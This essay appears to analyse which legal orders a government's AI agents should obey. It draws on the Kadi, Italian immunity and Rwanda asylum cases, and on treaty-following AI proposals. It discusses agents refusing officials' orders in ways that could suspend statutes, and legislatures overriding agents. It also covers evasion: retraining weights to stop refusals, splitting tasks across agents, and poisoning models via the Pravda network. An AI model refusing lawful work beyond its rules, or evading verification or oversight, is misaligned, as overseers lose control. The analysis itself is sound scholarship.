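In October 2001 a UN Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people associated with Osama bin Laden. The European Union froze his assets under a regulation that copied the UN list. Nobody showed him the evidence against him or gave him a hearing.

The EU's lower court ruled against Kadi in 2005. It held that the UN Charter took priority, so it could test the UN Security Council's measures only against peremptory norms, and it found no breach. On appeal in 2008, the EU Court of Justice judged the case under the EU's own legal order. It reasoned that the EU's founding treaties serve as its constitution and that no international agreement can excuse an EU regulation from respecting fundamental rights. It annulled the regulation as far as it concerned Kadi because it violated his rights to be heard, to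 judicial review and to property. The judges stressed that they were reviewing only the EU's regulation, not the Security Council's resolution.

The Court left the freeze on Kadi's money in place for up to three months so that the EU could repair its procedure. The European Commission sent him a short summary of the reasons and listed him again. He sued again and won in 2010. By then, partly in response to such cases, the Security Council had created an ombudsperson to examine requests for removal from the list. The UN removed him in October 2012. In July 2013 the EU Court of Justice dismissed the last appeals against him, finding that the authorities had not substantiated any of their allegations.

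Between 2001 and 2008, a bank's or ministry's AI agent could have justified freezing Kadi's account under both the UN Charter and the EU regulation then in force. An agent that gave priority to the EU's fundamental rights would have objected. Applying only the peremptory norms of international law would not have helped Kadi, as the 2005 ruling shows.

### Judgment 238/2014: Italy and the International Court

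After Germany won its case in 2012, Italy passed a law requiring its courts to dismiss claims over Nazi war crimes. A court in Florence had three such claims before it. One came from a man whom German forces had seized in Italy and deported to the Mauthausen concentration camp in 1944. The judge asked the Italian Constitutional Court whether he had to dismiss the claims.

The Constitutional Court answered in October 2014 that he did not. According to the English translation in Italyspractice's *CC Judgment 238/2014*, the court accepted that the International Court had stated the customary rule on immunity correctly, and held that no Italian court could question that interpretation. But custom enters Italian law through the constitution, and Italian judges had long held that the constitution's fundamental principles, which they call "counter-limits", restrict what may enter. Barring the claims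 would have completely sacrificed the victims' right to go to court, so the Constitutional Court held that the immunity rule had no effect in Italy for these crimes. It also struck down the law that required judges to comply with the 2012 ruling.

The judges were partly hoping to change international law. They recalled that in the early twentieth century, Italian and Belgian courts had helped end states' immunity for commercial dealings by refusing to grant it. When a national court breaks with customary international law, it can take decades to find out whether the court has started a new rule or only violated the old one.

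Few other countries followed Italy this time, and the claims continued. Germany told the International Court of Justice in *Questions of Jurisdictional Immunities of the State and Measures of Constraint* (2024) that, by 2022, claimants had brought at least 25 new cases and Italian courts had ruled in at least 15. Germany sued Italy again on 29 April 2022. The next day, Italy issued a decree that created a fund to compensate the victims and stopped them from seizing German property. The Italian Constitutional Court (2023) explained in a press release on its judgment 159/2023 that people who win a final judgment can claim from the fund if they had sued by 28 June 2023.

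That judgment upheld the arrangement. Victims can have an Italian court declare that Germany wronged them, but Italy pays. Völkerrechtsblog's *From Rome with Love* argued that Germany should not withdraw its new case, or should at least give its reasons if it did. In December 2024 the International Court suspended the case at Germany's request, pending the end of certain proceedings in Italy. The compromise over payment came from politicians and did not follow from either court's ranking of the law.

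### Whose point of view should the AI take?

Courts rank legal orders differently, so engineers have no agreed ranking to copy into an AI. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen believed that all law forms a single system, yet even he thought that legal science could not show whether national or international law stands at the top, and he regarded that as a political choice. Designers of a government's AI have to make the same choice, and if they don't make it deliberately, the model will pick up a view on the question from its training data.

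One reason to take the international view is that it is the same for every government, whereas domestic rankings vary. But it isn't neutral, since it would have the agent withhold work that its own country's constitution requires. Under a domestic view, the agent would act within its officials' authority but would sometimes put its country in breach of promises to other countries, as Texas did.

Designers also cannot assume that the international view protects people better. It would have given Medellín his review and stopped the deportation flight, but in Kadi's case it supported freezing his assets without a hearing. An AI agent that put the International Court's ruling first would also have refused a Florence clerk's instruction to schedule the Mauthausen survivor's case for trial.

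## What order of priority could an AI be given?

Designers do not have to put one legal order first in every case. They could let domestic law decide most questions and reserve a few for international law, or have the agent hold back whenever any body of law forbids an act. Four rules of priority cover the main options:

- Domestic-first: the agent follows the state's own law, including any international law that it adopts, and ignores the rest.
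- Consistent-reading: domestic law still has the last word, but where it is ambiguous, the agent chooses the reading that keeps the state within its international obligations.
- Peremptory-minimum: the agent follows domestic law but never helps to breach a peremptory norm, even if a statute orders it to.
- Every-law: the agent does only what domestic law and all of the state's international obligations permit.

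Under all four rules, the agent stays within the powers that domestic law gives it. International law can stop the agent from doing something a statute allows, but it cannot give the agent new powers. For example, if a detention breached a treaty, none of the rules would let the agent unlock the detention centre on that ground.

### When no action is lawful

The every-law rule requires the agent to choose an action that every body of law permits, and refusal counts as an action. If *P*₁, *P*₂, … *P*ₙ are the sets of actions that each body of law permits, the agent must choose from their intersection, *P*₁ ∩ *P*₂ ∩ … ∩ *P*ₙ. Adding another body of law can shrink the intersection or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it.

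An AI agent asked to book a man's deportation flight to a country where he would be in danger of torture can book it or refuse. A statute that lets the minister deport him permits both actions, but the Convention against Torture permits only refusal, so the agent refuses. However many laws apply, the agent can comply with all of them by refusing, as long as they only prohibit things and none of them prohibits doing nothing.

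Now suppose the statute requires the minister to deport the man. Domestic law then permits only the booking and the Convention permits only refusal, so no option complies with both. Governments have been in this position, for example when the EU froze Yassin Kadi's money and when the Netherlands had to decide whether to surrender Sergeant Short.

An AI agent will be left without a lawful option less often than its government will. A statute usually places a duty on a minister or an official, who can carry it out without the agent's help. If the agent declines to help and explains why, officials can still obey the statute, and the minister has to resolve the conflict between laws. But this works only while the ministry still has people who can do the job. If agents have replaced the caseworkers who handle deportations, the agents' refusal stops the deportations and in effect suspends the statute.

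An agent that must obey every applicable law needs a fallback for cases where no action complies with all of them. Its designers could rank the laws for those cases, but that would mean adopting one of the other priority rules. The agent could instead weigh what is at stake under each obligation, as the Dutch Supreme Court did in the Short case, but that would give a judge's discretion to a system that may handle thousands of cases in the same way. It is usually better to hand the conflict to a human with the authority to resolve it.

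### An asylum claim under the Safety of Rwanda Act

Imagine that in May 2024 a deserter from the Syrian army reaches England in a small boat and claims asylum. A Home Office official tells an AI agent to issue a notice removing him to Rwanda, which would decide his claim instead. The man fears that Rwanda would reject the claim and send him back to Syria, where the government tortures deserters.

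International law forbids this kind of return under the principle of non-refoulement. According to the press summary of the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of AAA (Syria) and others)* (2023), states must not return asylum seekers, directly or indirectly, to a country where they would face persecution or a real risk of torture or inhuman treatment. That ruling had blocked removals to Rwanda six months before the deserter arrived.

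Section 2 of the UK Parliament's *Safety of Rwanda (Asylum and Immigration) Act 2024* required decision-makers to treat Rwanda as safe. It also barred courts from considering claims that Rwanda would break its treaty promise to send people nowhere except back to the UK. The Act defined a safe country as one to which the UK could remove people in compliance with all its relevant international obligations. Officials therefore had to assume that removals to Rwanda complied with international law, which went further than overriding that law. An AI agent looking for a reading of the Act that avoided a conflict with international law could not have changed the result, because under the Act's definition there was no conflict. Parliament also disapplied the section of the Human Rights Act that requires courts to read statutes compatibly with Convention rights where possible.

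Section 4 allowed an official to find Rwanda unsafe for a particular person only on "compelling evidence" about his own circumstances, and not because Rwanda might send him on to another country. Suppose the deserter also has a serious illness, and there is some evidence that he could not get treatment for it in Rwanda. "Compelling" is vague enough that a consistent reading could affect the decision in his case.

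The rules also lead to different results depending on whether the law allowed or required his removal. In May 2024 the law only allowed it. The Illegal Migration Act 2023 contained a duty to remove people who arrived as he did, but the government never brought that duty into force. The table shows what the agent would do in each case, and what it would do if the illness were the only problem.

| Rule | Rwanda may send him to Syria; removal is optional | Same risk; removal is compulsory | The illness is the only problem |
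|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic-first | Issues the notice | Issues the notice | Issues it unless the evidence is "compelling" in the ordinary sense |
| Consistent-reading | Issues the notice | Issues the notice | Reads "compelling" more generously, so it is more likely to find Rwanda unsafe for him |
| Peremptory-minimum | Refuses if its designers count the ban on return to torture as peremptory; otherwise issues the notice | Same answer | Same answer as domestic-first |
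| Every-law | Withholds the notice and suggests that the UK consider his claim itself | No action satisfies every law, so it needs a fallback | Withholds the notice if removal would breach the European Convention on Human Rights |

The every-law agent reaches its answer only if it relies on international sources to determine what international law requires. If it accepted Parliament's definition of a safe country, it would conclude that the removal complied with every treaty and issue the notice.

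Whether anyone breaches section 2 also depends on how the agent withholds the notice. If the agent decided the case in the minister's name and ruled that Rwanda was unsafe, the minister would breach the section. If it passed the file to an immigration officer without deciding, nobody would be in breach, because the section applied only to decisions by ministers, officers and courts. The officer could then choose to have the claim considered in the UK.

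Although Parliament has since repealed the Act, British law can still produce milder versions of the same conflict. According to Right to Remain's *The Border Security, Asylum, Immigration Act 2025 is now law*, the UK keeps a "white list" of countries whose nationals it presumes to be safe at home. Officials can treat these people's asylum claims as clearly unfounded, leaving them very limited rights of appeal.

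### Is the ban on returning refugees peremptory?

How a peremptory-minimum agent treats the deserter depends on whether the ban on returning people to danger (non-refoulement) is a peremptory norm. Bishop (2024) argued in *Jus cogens*, while the Rwanda bill was before Parliament, that the bill was unenforceable because peremptory norms forbid a state to facilitate or subcontract torture. The Cartagena Declaration of 1984, adopted by a group of Latin American officials and experts, had gone further and called on states to recognise the whole principle of non-refoulement as a peremptory norm.

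However, the ban on return is not on the International Law Commission's list. The Refugee Convention also lets a state return a refugee if it has reasonable grounds to regard that person as a danger to its security. Sceptics doubt that a norm that allows no departures could contain such an exception. Supporters can reply that an exception may be part of the norm itself, just as the ban on aggression allows self-defence.

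The case for the ban on returning people to torture is stronger, because the Convention against Torture contains no security exception. Designers could include this ban in the minimum and leave out the wider refugee rule. The deserter would then be safe from removal, but a man who faced prison at home for his religion might not be.

Bishop's conclusion goes too far if it means that British judges could have ignored the Act, since on the orthodox view they must apply a clear statute. But an AI agent can decline to help with a removal without anyone deciding that the statute is invalid. Its designers would only need to have chosen a minimum that covers the case.

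### How sure must the agent be?

The agent will often be unsure whether an act is illegal. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the agent estimate the likelihood of a breach and proceed only if the risk falls within an "acceptable legal risk", which the treaty could define. Designers would have to set a similar threshold for any other body of law.

The next table uses invented probabilities. Suppose the agent estimates a 3 per cent chance that removing the deserter is illegal under British law, a 25 per cent chance that it is illegal under either British law or peremptory norms, and a 70 per cent chance once it counts all the UK's treaties. It refuses if the chance is above the threshold.

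| Rule | Invented chance of illegality | Threshold of 10% | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic-first or consistent-reading | 3% | Issues the notice | Issues the notice | Issues the notice |
| Peremptory-minimum | 25% | Refuses | Issues the notice | Issues the notice |
| Every-law | 70% | Refuses | Refuses | Issues the notice |

At a threshold of 80 per cent, the strictest rule has the same result as the laxest. A government could announce that its agents obey every treaty it has signed, then undo that promise by setting a threshold that few people would see. It should therefore publish the threshold along with the rule.

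A low threshold causes the opposite problem for the every-law rule, because small risks add up. If five bodies of law each have an independent 5 per cent chance of forbidding an act, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. An agent with a threshold of 10 per cent would refuse, although it would have gone ahead under any one of the five laws alone. (In practice the total would usually be lower, because laws that share a purpose tend to forbid the same acts.)

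The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the chance that the act is illegal, *H* the harm from carrying out an illegal act, and *C* the harm from refusing a lawful one. The expected harm is *pH* if the agent goes ahead and (1 − *p*)*C* if it refuses, so refusal is better when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). If wrongly removing the deserter is nine times as bad as wrongly keeping him, the threshold is 10 per cent. For a small tax refund, the two mistakes may be about equally bad, which would put the threshold at about 50 per cent.

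This can resemble the reasoning of an AI henchman, which breaks the law whenever doing so is advantageous, but the henchman weighs the chance of getting caught and the loss to its principal, whereas this agent weighs the chance that the act is illegal and the harm to everyone affected. The formula's weakness is that if an official convinces the agent that refusal would be catastrophic, *C* becomes enormous and the threshold rises towards 100 per cent. Designers should therefore cap the threshold, so that no claimed benefit lets the agent do something that it rates as almost certainly illegal.

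### Refusing, abstaining and referring

An agent that doubts whether the notice is legal has three alternatives to issuing it. It can refuse and tell the official why. It can abstain, leaving the file untouched and giving no view on the law. Or it can refer the case, with its reasons for doubt, to a person with authority to decide.

The agent protects the deserter best by refusing if the official is determined to remove him. But the agent may be wrong, and the same mistake, repeated across cases, could block thousands of lawful decisions.

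An AI system can safely abstain only when delay is harmless. The deserter stays in England while his file waits, but a prisoner may be due for release tomorrow, and a family may have no income until someone approves its benefits. Abstaining without explanation also hides the problem, since the official may assume that the system has failed and give the job to another one.

Referring a case to a human often gives the smallest expected loss. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wrongful removal counts as a loss of 90 units, a wrongful refusal as 10, and a human review as 2. If the reviewer always gets the law right, the agent should issue the notice when the chance of illegality is below about 2 per cent, refuse when it is above 80 per cent, and refer everything in between. All three probabilities in the table above, including the 3 per cent, would lead to a referral.

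Real reviewers make mistakes, and some approve whatever the computer sends them. Suppose the chance of illegality is 25 per cent and the reviewer approves half of the illegal notices. The expected loss from a referral then rises from 2 units to 13.25, which is worse than the 7.5 units from refusing outright.

The reviewer also needs the legal power to say no. Under the Rwanda Act, an officer who received the deserter's file would have had to treat Rwanda as safe, but could still have chosen to let the UK consider the claim. If removal had been compulsory, referring the file to the officer would only have delayed the notice.

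Sometimes the law requires a human decision. If the European Court of Human Rights had asked the UK to halt the deserter's removal while the court considered his case, under section 5 of the Act only a minister "acting in person" could have decided whether to comply. The agent would have had to refer that question to a minister, whatever probability it assigned.

O'Keefe and colleagues think an AI agent should consult human lawyers in some situations, but warn that doing so for every legal question would make it far less efficient. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that law-abiding people mostly rely on habit and see a lawyer only when they are unsure. It suggests that agents could save detailed analysis for doubtful cases and reuse reasoning from similar cases. This would take less work, but the agents would also repeat any mistake in the reasoning they reused.

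Designers must also decide what the agent does if the reviewer tells it to go ahead. When a statute conflicts with an ordinary treaty obligation, the agent should normally proceed, because resolving such conflicts is the reviewer's job. If the agent is nearly certain that the act would be torture or another breach of the peremptory minimum, it should still refuse. Otherwise an official who wanted an atrocity could have the agent carry it out by approving its referral.

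### Weighing the rules

The domestic-first rule is the most predictable, because officials already work with domestic law and courts regularly settle its meaning. Domestic law can change abruptly. A British agent would have had to stop preparing removals to Rwanda in November 2023 and could have started again in April 2024. But both changes were public, so anyone could tell what the agent would do the next day. A consistent-reading agent is a little harder to predict, since it has to decide when a statute is ambiguous. Designers can make a peremptory minimum more predictable by writing out what it covers, including whether it forbids returning people to places where they would be tortured. Doing the same for the every-law rule is much harder, because few officials could say in advance what dozens of treaties permit.

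Domestic law also has the strongest claim to legitimacy in a democracy, but the Rwanda Act tests that claim. An elected Parliament passed it, yet it made judges accept as fact something that the country's highest court had rejected five months earlier. In *Dangerous act repealed as new bill introduced*, the president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, says the Act undermined the rule of law. Defenders of the domestic-first rule can answer that democracy corrected the mistake, because voters chose a new government in July 2024, which dropped the scheme, and Parliament then repealed the Act. That is a good answer for people who can vote and are able to wait, but it would not have helped the deserter if he had already been in a Syrian prison.

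Critics of the peremptory-minimum rule may say that it lets engineers overrule Parliament. Parliament could meet this objection by adopting the minimum itself, in a statute that lists the prohibited acts. It could later repeal the statute, but only openly. An every-law agent is harder to defend against this objection. The state did agree to its treaties, but British governments ratify treaties on the understanding that Parliament can still legislate against them. The agent would take much of that power away without a vote, especially once few human officials were left to do what it declined to do.

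The every-law rule most benefits people outside the state, such as foreigners under surveillance or refugees at the border, who have no vote on the laws that affect them. But if a treaty and a statute conflict over whether to admit a boatload of refugees, an agent following the rule leaves them at sea while it waits for an answer. A duty to save life should therefore take priority over the agent's general preference for holding back.

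Governments will also worry about rivals whose AI agents follow a laxer rule. In a cyber operation or a war, an agent that stops to check dozens of treaties could lose to one that doesn't check any. This concern hardly matters in asylum cases, because no rival gains anything when Britain declines to send a Syrian to Rwanda.

Kolt and colleagues respond that nobody yet knows whether following the law makes AI systems perform worse, and that it could make them more useful in high-stakes work. *Treaty-Following AI* adds that lawless agents could make other governments less willing to make agreements, because those governments could not tell whether an agent broke a treaty on orders or on its own initiative and might assume the worst. This won't reassure a state whose enemy is already attacking and doesn't care about its own reputation. But much of that state's disadvantage would come from delays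 and mistaken refusals, which it can reduce by preparing legal advice in advance and keeping a reviewer on call, without exempting its AI systems from a body of law.

The agent should probably read domestic law consistently with international law where it can, refuse to breach a minimum set of peremptory norms that expressly includes the ban on return to torture, and refer a case when a clear statute conflicts with any other international obligation. It would refuse to issue the deserter's notice even if a statute required it. If his illness were his only ground for staying, the agent would read "compelling evidence" generously. If the statute still clearly required removal, it would refer the case to an officer, who could order the removal.

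## Can states bind their AI to a treaty of their choice?

A government that chooses which laws its AI agents follow can change its choice at any time, so a rival government can't rely on that choice to predict what the agents will do next year. If two rivals could build agents that refuse to breach a treaty between them, and each could check that the other had done so, they might make agreements that now seem too risky.

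### Promises that depend on AI agents

O'Keefe illustrated the problem in *Law-Following AI 3* (2022) with two leading AI companies, X and Y. They consider sharing the profits from advanced AI if both take the same safety measures, so that neither has to race the other. But X worries that Y's AI agent, whose goal is to raise the value of Y's shares, could create a second agent that secretly earns money and mails cheques straight to Y's shareholders. X would struggle to claim its share because the money might never pass through Y, so it turns down a deal that would have benefited both companies.

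O'Keefe's solution was a contract under which both companies would use only law-following agents and instruct them to treat the contract as binding. A neutral inspector, sworn to confidentiality, could examine the agents. In a dispute, neither company could use AI that the other could not also use freely. If a term was ambiguous, the agents would follow the stricter reading.

Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi develop this idea for states in *Treaty-Following AI*. They propose agents that carry out a government's instructions but refuse any act that would breach a treaty the government has designated. They mainly consider new treaties on AI, which might ban using agents to support coups or attack critical infrastructure. They expect governments to accept such treaties more readily because less intrusive inspections would be enough. A rival would need to check how the agents are built, but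 not read the orders officials give them.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest a similar step that the United States could take alone. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American models should behave, to reassure rivals who fear it will use an AI lead to crush them.

Refusal works best for enforcing bans. Maas and Olasunkanmi also hope that treaty-following agents could secure promises to share the economic benefits of AI, but an agent cannot deliver a payment by refusing to act. Either an official has to order the payment, or the agent has to make it without orders, which few finance ministries would allow.

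### Working through a clause

Suppose countries A and B agree to this clause: "No party shall use an AI agent to attack infrastructure listed in the annex." The annex lists both countries' electricity grids. A's cyber command then tells its agent to hide code in the products of a company that supplies maintenance software to B's power stations. The code would do nothing for now, but A could use it to cut off B's electricity in a war. (This is a realistic worry. In February 2024, American agencies warned that hackers backed by China had entered the networks of energy and water organisations so that they could disrupt them in a crisis.)

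Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that the agent reason in writing before it acts, roughly as follows:

1. The agent looks for treaty issues in the goal it has received and in each step of its plan. The software company is not in the annex, but the power stations that use its products are.
2. It finds the clause that might forbid the plan and considers plausible readings. "Attack" might cover only operations that cause damage or a blackout, or it might include hiding code that makes a blackout possible.
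3. If the text does not settle the question, the agent consults other rules of international law, or the rulings of an arbitral body if the treaty has one. Suppose this body has already ruled that hidden code in a dam's control system counts as an attack. The agent then ranks the broader reading first.
4. It estimates the chance that the plan would breach the treaty, say 80 per cent, and compares this with the risk that the treaty allows, say 10 per cent.
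5. It refuses because the risk is too high, and suggests an alternative, such as studying the company's published manuals. If the risk had been below 10 per cent, it could have gone ahead.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind The Gap*, object that this procedure is merely advanced prompt engineering. They argue that a language model predicts text and does not weigh legal risk as a judge does, so its designers can only hope it will refuse. They prefer fixed controls over what the agent can reach, such as access permissions and sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments).

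Access controls are a good way to keep an agent away from the known addresses of B's power stations, but they don't show that a software company in a third country supplies those stations, or whether hiding code counts as an attack. A government could use both access controls and the model's own refusals. Whether the model truly deliberates matters less than how reliably it refuses when it should.

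Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Deeks and Hollis encountered this problem when they tested models on legal questions in *Large Language Models and International Law*. Maas and Olasunkanmi do not present their five steps as the best possible design, and in 2025 they thought existing agents were probably still too unreliable to use in this way. They suggest that governments could test the agents on many cases until both sides accept the answers, even if neither can confirm how the agents reached them. People already assess judges partly by whether their rulings are consistent, since nobody can read a judge's mind.

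### Why start with one treaty?

Maas and Olasunkanmi postpone work on AI that follows all of international law. They reason that agents that cannot follow a treaty written for them will not be able to follow the rest of international law. Agents that can follow such a treaty would be useful even if nothing more ambitious ever worked. A treaty also gives engineers an agreed text, which customary international law does not.

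This is a sensible order in which to develop the technology, but success with one treaty would not show that an agent could follow them all. Much of the difficulty in international law comes from conflicting obligations, which an agent with a single designated treaty can mostly avoid. The Dutch courts faced such a conflict when they had to decide whether to surrender Sergeant Short.

A treaty of the states' choice would also leave most people outside it unprotected. State A's agent would refuse to hide code in state B's grid but might hide it in the grid of state C, which never joined. Maas and Olasunkanmi themselves worry that other states might see such narrow treaties as a way to contract out of existing obligations.

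They base the scheme's legitimacy on state consent, which is central to most theories of international law. In their view, a text that governments have negotiated and accepted has a better claim to guide an AI than rules written by a company, a charity or a single state. They accept that outsiders may still consider a treaty unjust.

Consent is a good answer to A's generals if they complain that the agent refused an order, because their own government agreed to the limit. It is a weaker answer to A's citizens if A is a dictatorship, or to people in C, who were not asked. This weakness hardly matters for a ban on attacking power grids, but it would matter a great deal if two dictatorships designated a treaty requiring each to return the other's exiles, because their agents might then refuse to process an exile's asylum claim.

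### Who is responsible if the agent breaks the treaty?

Suppose A's agent goes ahead after all, and the code causes a blackout in B. To hold A responsible, B must show that the agent's act is attributable to A under the Articles on State Responsibility. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn of a possible gap. If the agent is not a legal person and its acts are not attributable to A, the blackout would not count as A's breach of the treaty. A might still be responsible for failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm to other states, but that is a narrower obligation.

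Several of the Articles could close the gap.

| Article | What counts as the state's conduct | How it could cover A's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Acts of state organs | A's law makes the agent an organ, or the agent depends so completely on A that it counts as one |
| 5 | Acts of other bodies with governmental powers | A's law gives the agent such powers |
| 7 | Acts of these organs and bodies that exceed their authority or go against instructions | The agent attacks the grid against orders |
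| 8 | Acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | A's officers instruct the agent and can stop it |
| 11 | Acts that the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A accepts responsibility for what the agent did |

Maas and Olasunkanmi would treat the agent as an organ that depends completely on the state, as something under the state's control, or as something whose acts the state has adopted, and they see no need to make it a legal person. Dependence should be fairly easy to prove, because the agent cannot run without the state's computers and officials can switch it off.

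One obstacle is that, under the International Law Commission's commentary on the Articles, conduct counts as an act of the state only if people did, or failed to do, at least part of it. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that people usually deploy, configure and instruct the agent, and that this may be enough. In ordinary cases B may not need that argument, because an officer who tells an agent to attack the grid is a state official, so her order is already A's act.

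The hard case is an agent that attacks the grid against orders. Article 7 covers disobedience, but only by organs and bodies with governmental powers. B would therefore have a stronger case if the agent counted as an organ than if B had to rely on A's control over it. A and B could avoid the dispute by agreeing in the treaty that each is responsible for every agent it deploys. Maas and Olasunkanmi also recommend naming the agents that the treaty covers. Otherwise, a sophisticated agent might reason that the treaty binds only states, so the agent is free to attack.

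### How would the agent interpret the treaty?

Articles 31 to 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contain the standard rules for interpreting treaties. These rules are also customary international law, so they bind even states that never ratified the Convention, such as the United States. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that the Convention does not specify who may interpret a treaty. They conclude that an AI agent may apply the rules to guide its own conduct, although its interpretations would not bind anyone else.

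Under Article 31, the agent starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The word "attack" ordinarily suggests harm, so hiding inactive code might not count. But if A and B say in the preamble that they want to free their citizens from the fear of wartime blackouts, the broader reading becomes more plausible. The agent must also consider later agreements between A and B, how they have applied the treaty in practice, and other relevant rules that bind them both. In humanitarian law, "attacks" are acts of violence, which again favours the narrower reading.

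If the meaning is still unclear, or the result would be absurd, Article 32 lets the agent consult the negotiating records. These might show that the diplomats deleted a ban on "gaining access" to the grid. Article 33 applies if the treaty exists in several languages. For example, B's version might use a word that can also mean "intrusion". The two versions normally have equal authority, so the agent must look for the meaning that best reconciles them.

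An agent could apply all these rules competently and still arrive at either reading. It might also lack documents it needs, since negotiating records are often scattered or closed to the public. A government could also fake evidence of how states have applied a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33 per cent of the time. A could use the same method to spread the claim that both countries have always considered inactive code harmless. To prevent this, the treaty could restrict the agents to an authenticated record of state practice.

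A and B can also agree on special rules of interpretation. They could define "attack" to include hiding code, list individual substations and undersea cables, and have an arbitral body rule on hypothetical cases in advance. An agent can search a long treaty quickly, but diplomats would have to negotiate every page, and a longer text is more likely to contain contradictions. Governments may also resent the arbitral body. The United States accused the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body of exceeding its powers and blocked new appointments until the body had too few members to hear new appeals in December 2019.

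Even under shared rules, each state's agent may favour its own side. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy perfectly neutral agents, since government lawyers already choose defensible readings that suit their own side. They think states might tolerate minor differences, and an arbitral body could settle larger ones. O'Keefe's rule that agents follow the stricter reading would do more to prevent disputes. For example, neither agent would hide code in the other country's grid until the arbitral body had allowed it. The rule is less helpful if the treaty requires action, such as defending an ally, because holding back could breach it.

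### Getting around the treaty

A could try to evade the ban by giving the job to an agent the treaty does not cover. If the treaty applies only to cyber command's agents, the energy ministry or a private contractor could use its own. Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise this loophole and suggest that the treaty could cover every agent a government deploys, require governments to regulate private agents, or make governments responsible for all agents that operate from their territory. Broader coverage would close more loopholes but require more checking. A could also assign the job to human hackers, since the clause bans only the use of AI agents. A better clause would ban the attack however A carries it out, though A's human hackers might still ignore it.

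State A could also divide the work among several agents, with one finding out which software the power stations use, another writing the code and a third delivering the update. Each might conclude that its own part was legal and that another agent was responsible for any breach. Maas and Olasunkanmi raise this problem but do not solve it. State A could appoint another agent to review the whole operation, but officers could still hide parts of it from the reviewer.

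### Is the deployed model the agreed one?

B also needs evidence that A uses the model it agreed to use. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would have to verify both that the AI systems it knows about behave as promised and that there are no secret ones. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply retrain it to stop refusing. A new version would also need checking, even if the old one had passed.

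Maas and Olasunkanmi treat this as an open problem but suggest some methods. Inspectors could compare the weights of the running model with those of the approved version, or monitor a data centre's energy use for signs of hidden computation. Agents could also connect through a certified server that audits their legal judgments at random.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors for measurements such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary espionage. The last three need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. According to *Hardware-Level Governance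 of AI Compute* (2026), the mechanisms that treaties need most are still in research and development.

B's case is also difficult because Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. The methods might reveal that A was secretly training a large new model, but a single agent that hides code in one company's software would need far fewer chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that monitoring every copy of a model is difficult, and suggests using strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre that inspectors can watch closely. That would not help if A had already copied the weights elsewhere.

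Treaty-following AI therefore seems better suited to promises that a state could break only with many agents, or whose breach the other side would notice quickly. It is much less reassuring when one hidden agent could break the promise.

### Leaving the treaty

Maas and Olasunkanmi ask how an AI treaty should allow withdrawal but do not answer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the question for a treaty that limits the computing power used to train AI. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can leave a treaty on the treaty's own terms or if all the parties agree. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state normally cannot leave on its own unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. An unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only under strict conditions.

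Finke argues that states will be more willing to join a treaty, and less likely to cheat, if they have a plausible way to leave. The paper recommends four months' notice, partly because the fastest-built frontier data centre took about that long. Members would then have time to respond if a state outside the treaty began to catch up. An exit clause can also cause disputes. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the United Nations does not recognise its withdrawal.

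When a state gives notice that it will leave a treaty, its AI agent should keep following the treaty until the notice period ends. In December 2001, the United States gave six months' notice that it would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences. An agent following the treaty would have refused to help build such a defence until the withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and could have started work the next day.

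But A's engineers might be able to remove the restriction from its agents in an afternoon, however long the notice period. A's promise would be more credible if they could not. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), commitments made through AI agents may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, but threats made this way could be disastrous if, for example, a warning system raised a false alarm. If A could not override its agents, it also could not correct one that misread the treaty during a war.

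A compromise would let A end its promise and remove the restriction at any time without advance notice, but only in a way that immediately alerted B. B would then at least know that it needed to protect its grid. This would still depend on verification technology that both sides trusted.

### A later statute that contradicts the treaty

Suppose A has not withdrawn from the treaty, but its legislature passes a statute that orders its cyber command to hide code in B's grid. The treaty still binds A internationally, although domestic courts in many countries would apply the statute.

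Maas and Olasunkanmi do not say what the agent should do. They discuss the related question of whether agents in dualist states should follow the treaty itself or the statute that implements it. They think the agents could in many cases use the treaty text directly, as a kind of international standard.

That choice would largely determine what A's agent does after the new statute. If the agent follows the treaty text, it will keep refusing the operation, even though the legislature has ordered it. If it follows domestic law, it will obey, and B will have been protected only until A's legislature passed the statute.

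B would prefer an agent that follows the treaty text. But a democratic legislature is unlikely to accept that its country's AI may block a clear statute, and it would have good reason to object. A and B could agree that the agent will refuse orders from ministers and generals that breach the treaty, unless the legislature explicitly overrides it. The override would still breach the treaty, and A would have to notify B before the agent acted. This would prevent a president or general in a democracy from secretly breaking the treaty, but it would do little to restrain a dictator whose legislature passes whatever he wants.

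## How well do present models apply these bodies of law?

An agent can refuse to breach a treaty, statute or peremptory norm only if it can tell when an act would breach it. Researchers have tested this ability mostly with written questions and simulated wars. None of the studies below tested a large model released after May 2026, and some used models from 2024. Companies have since released stronger models, the best of which would probably score higher but may still make the same kinds of mistake.

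### Requests for obvious war crimes

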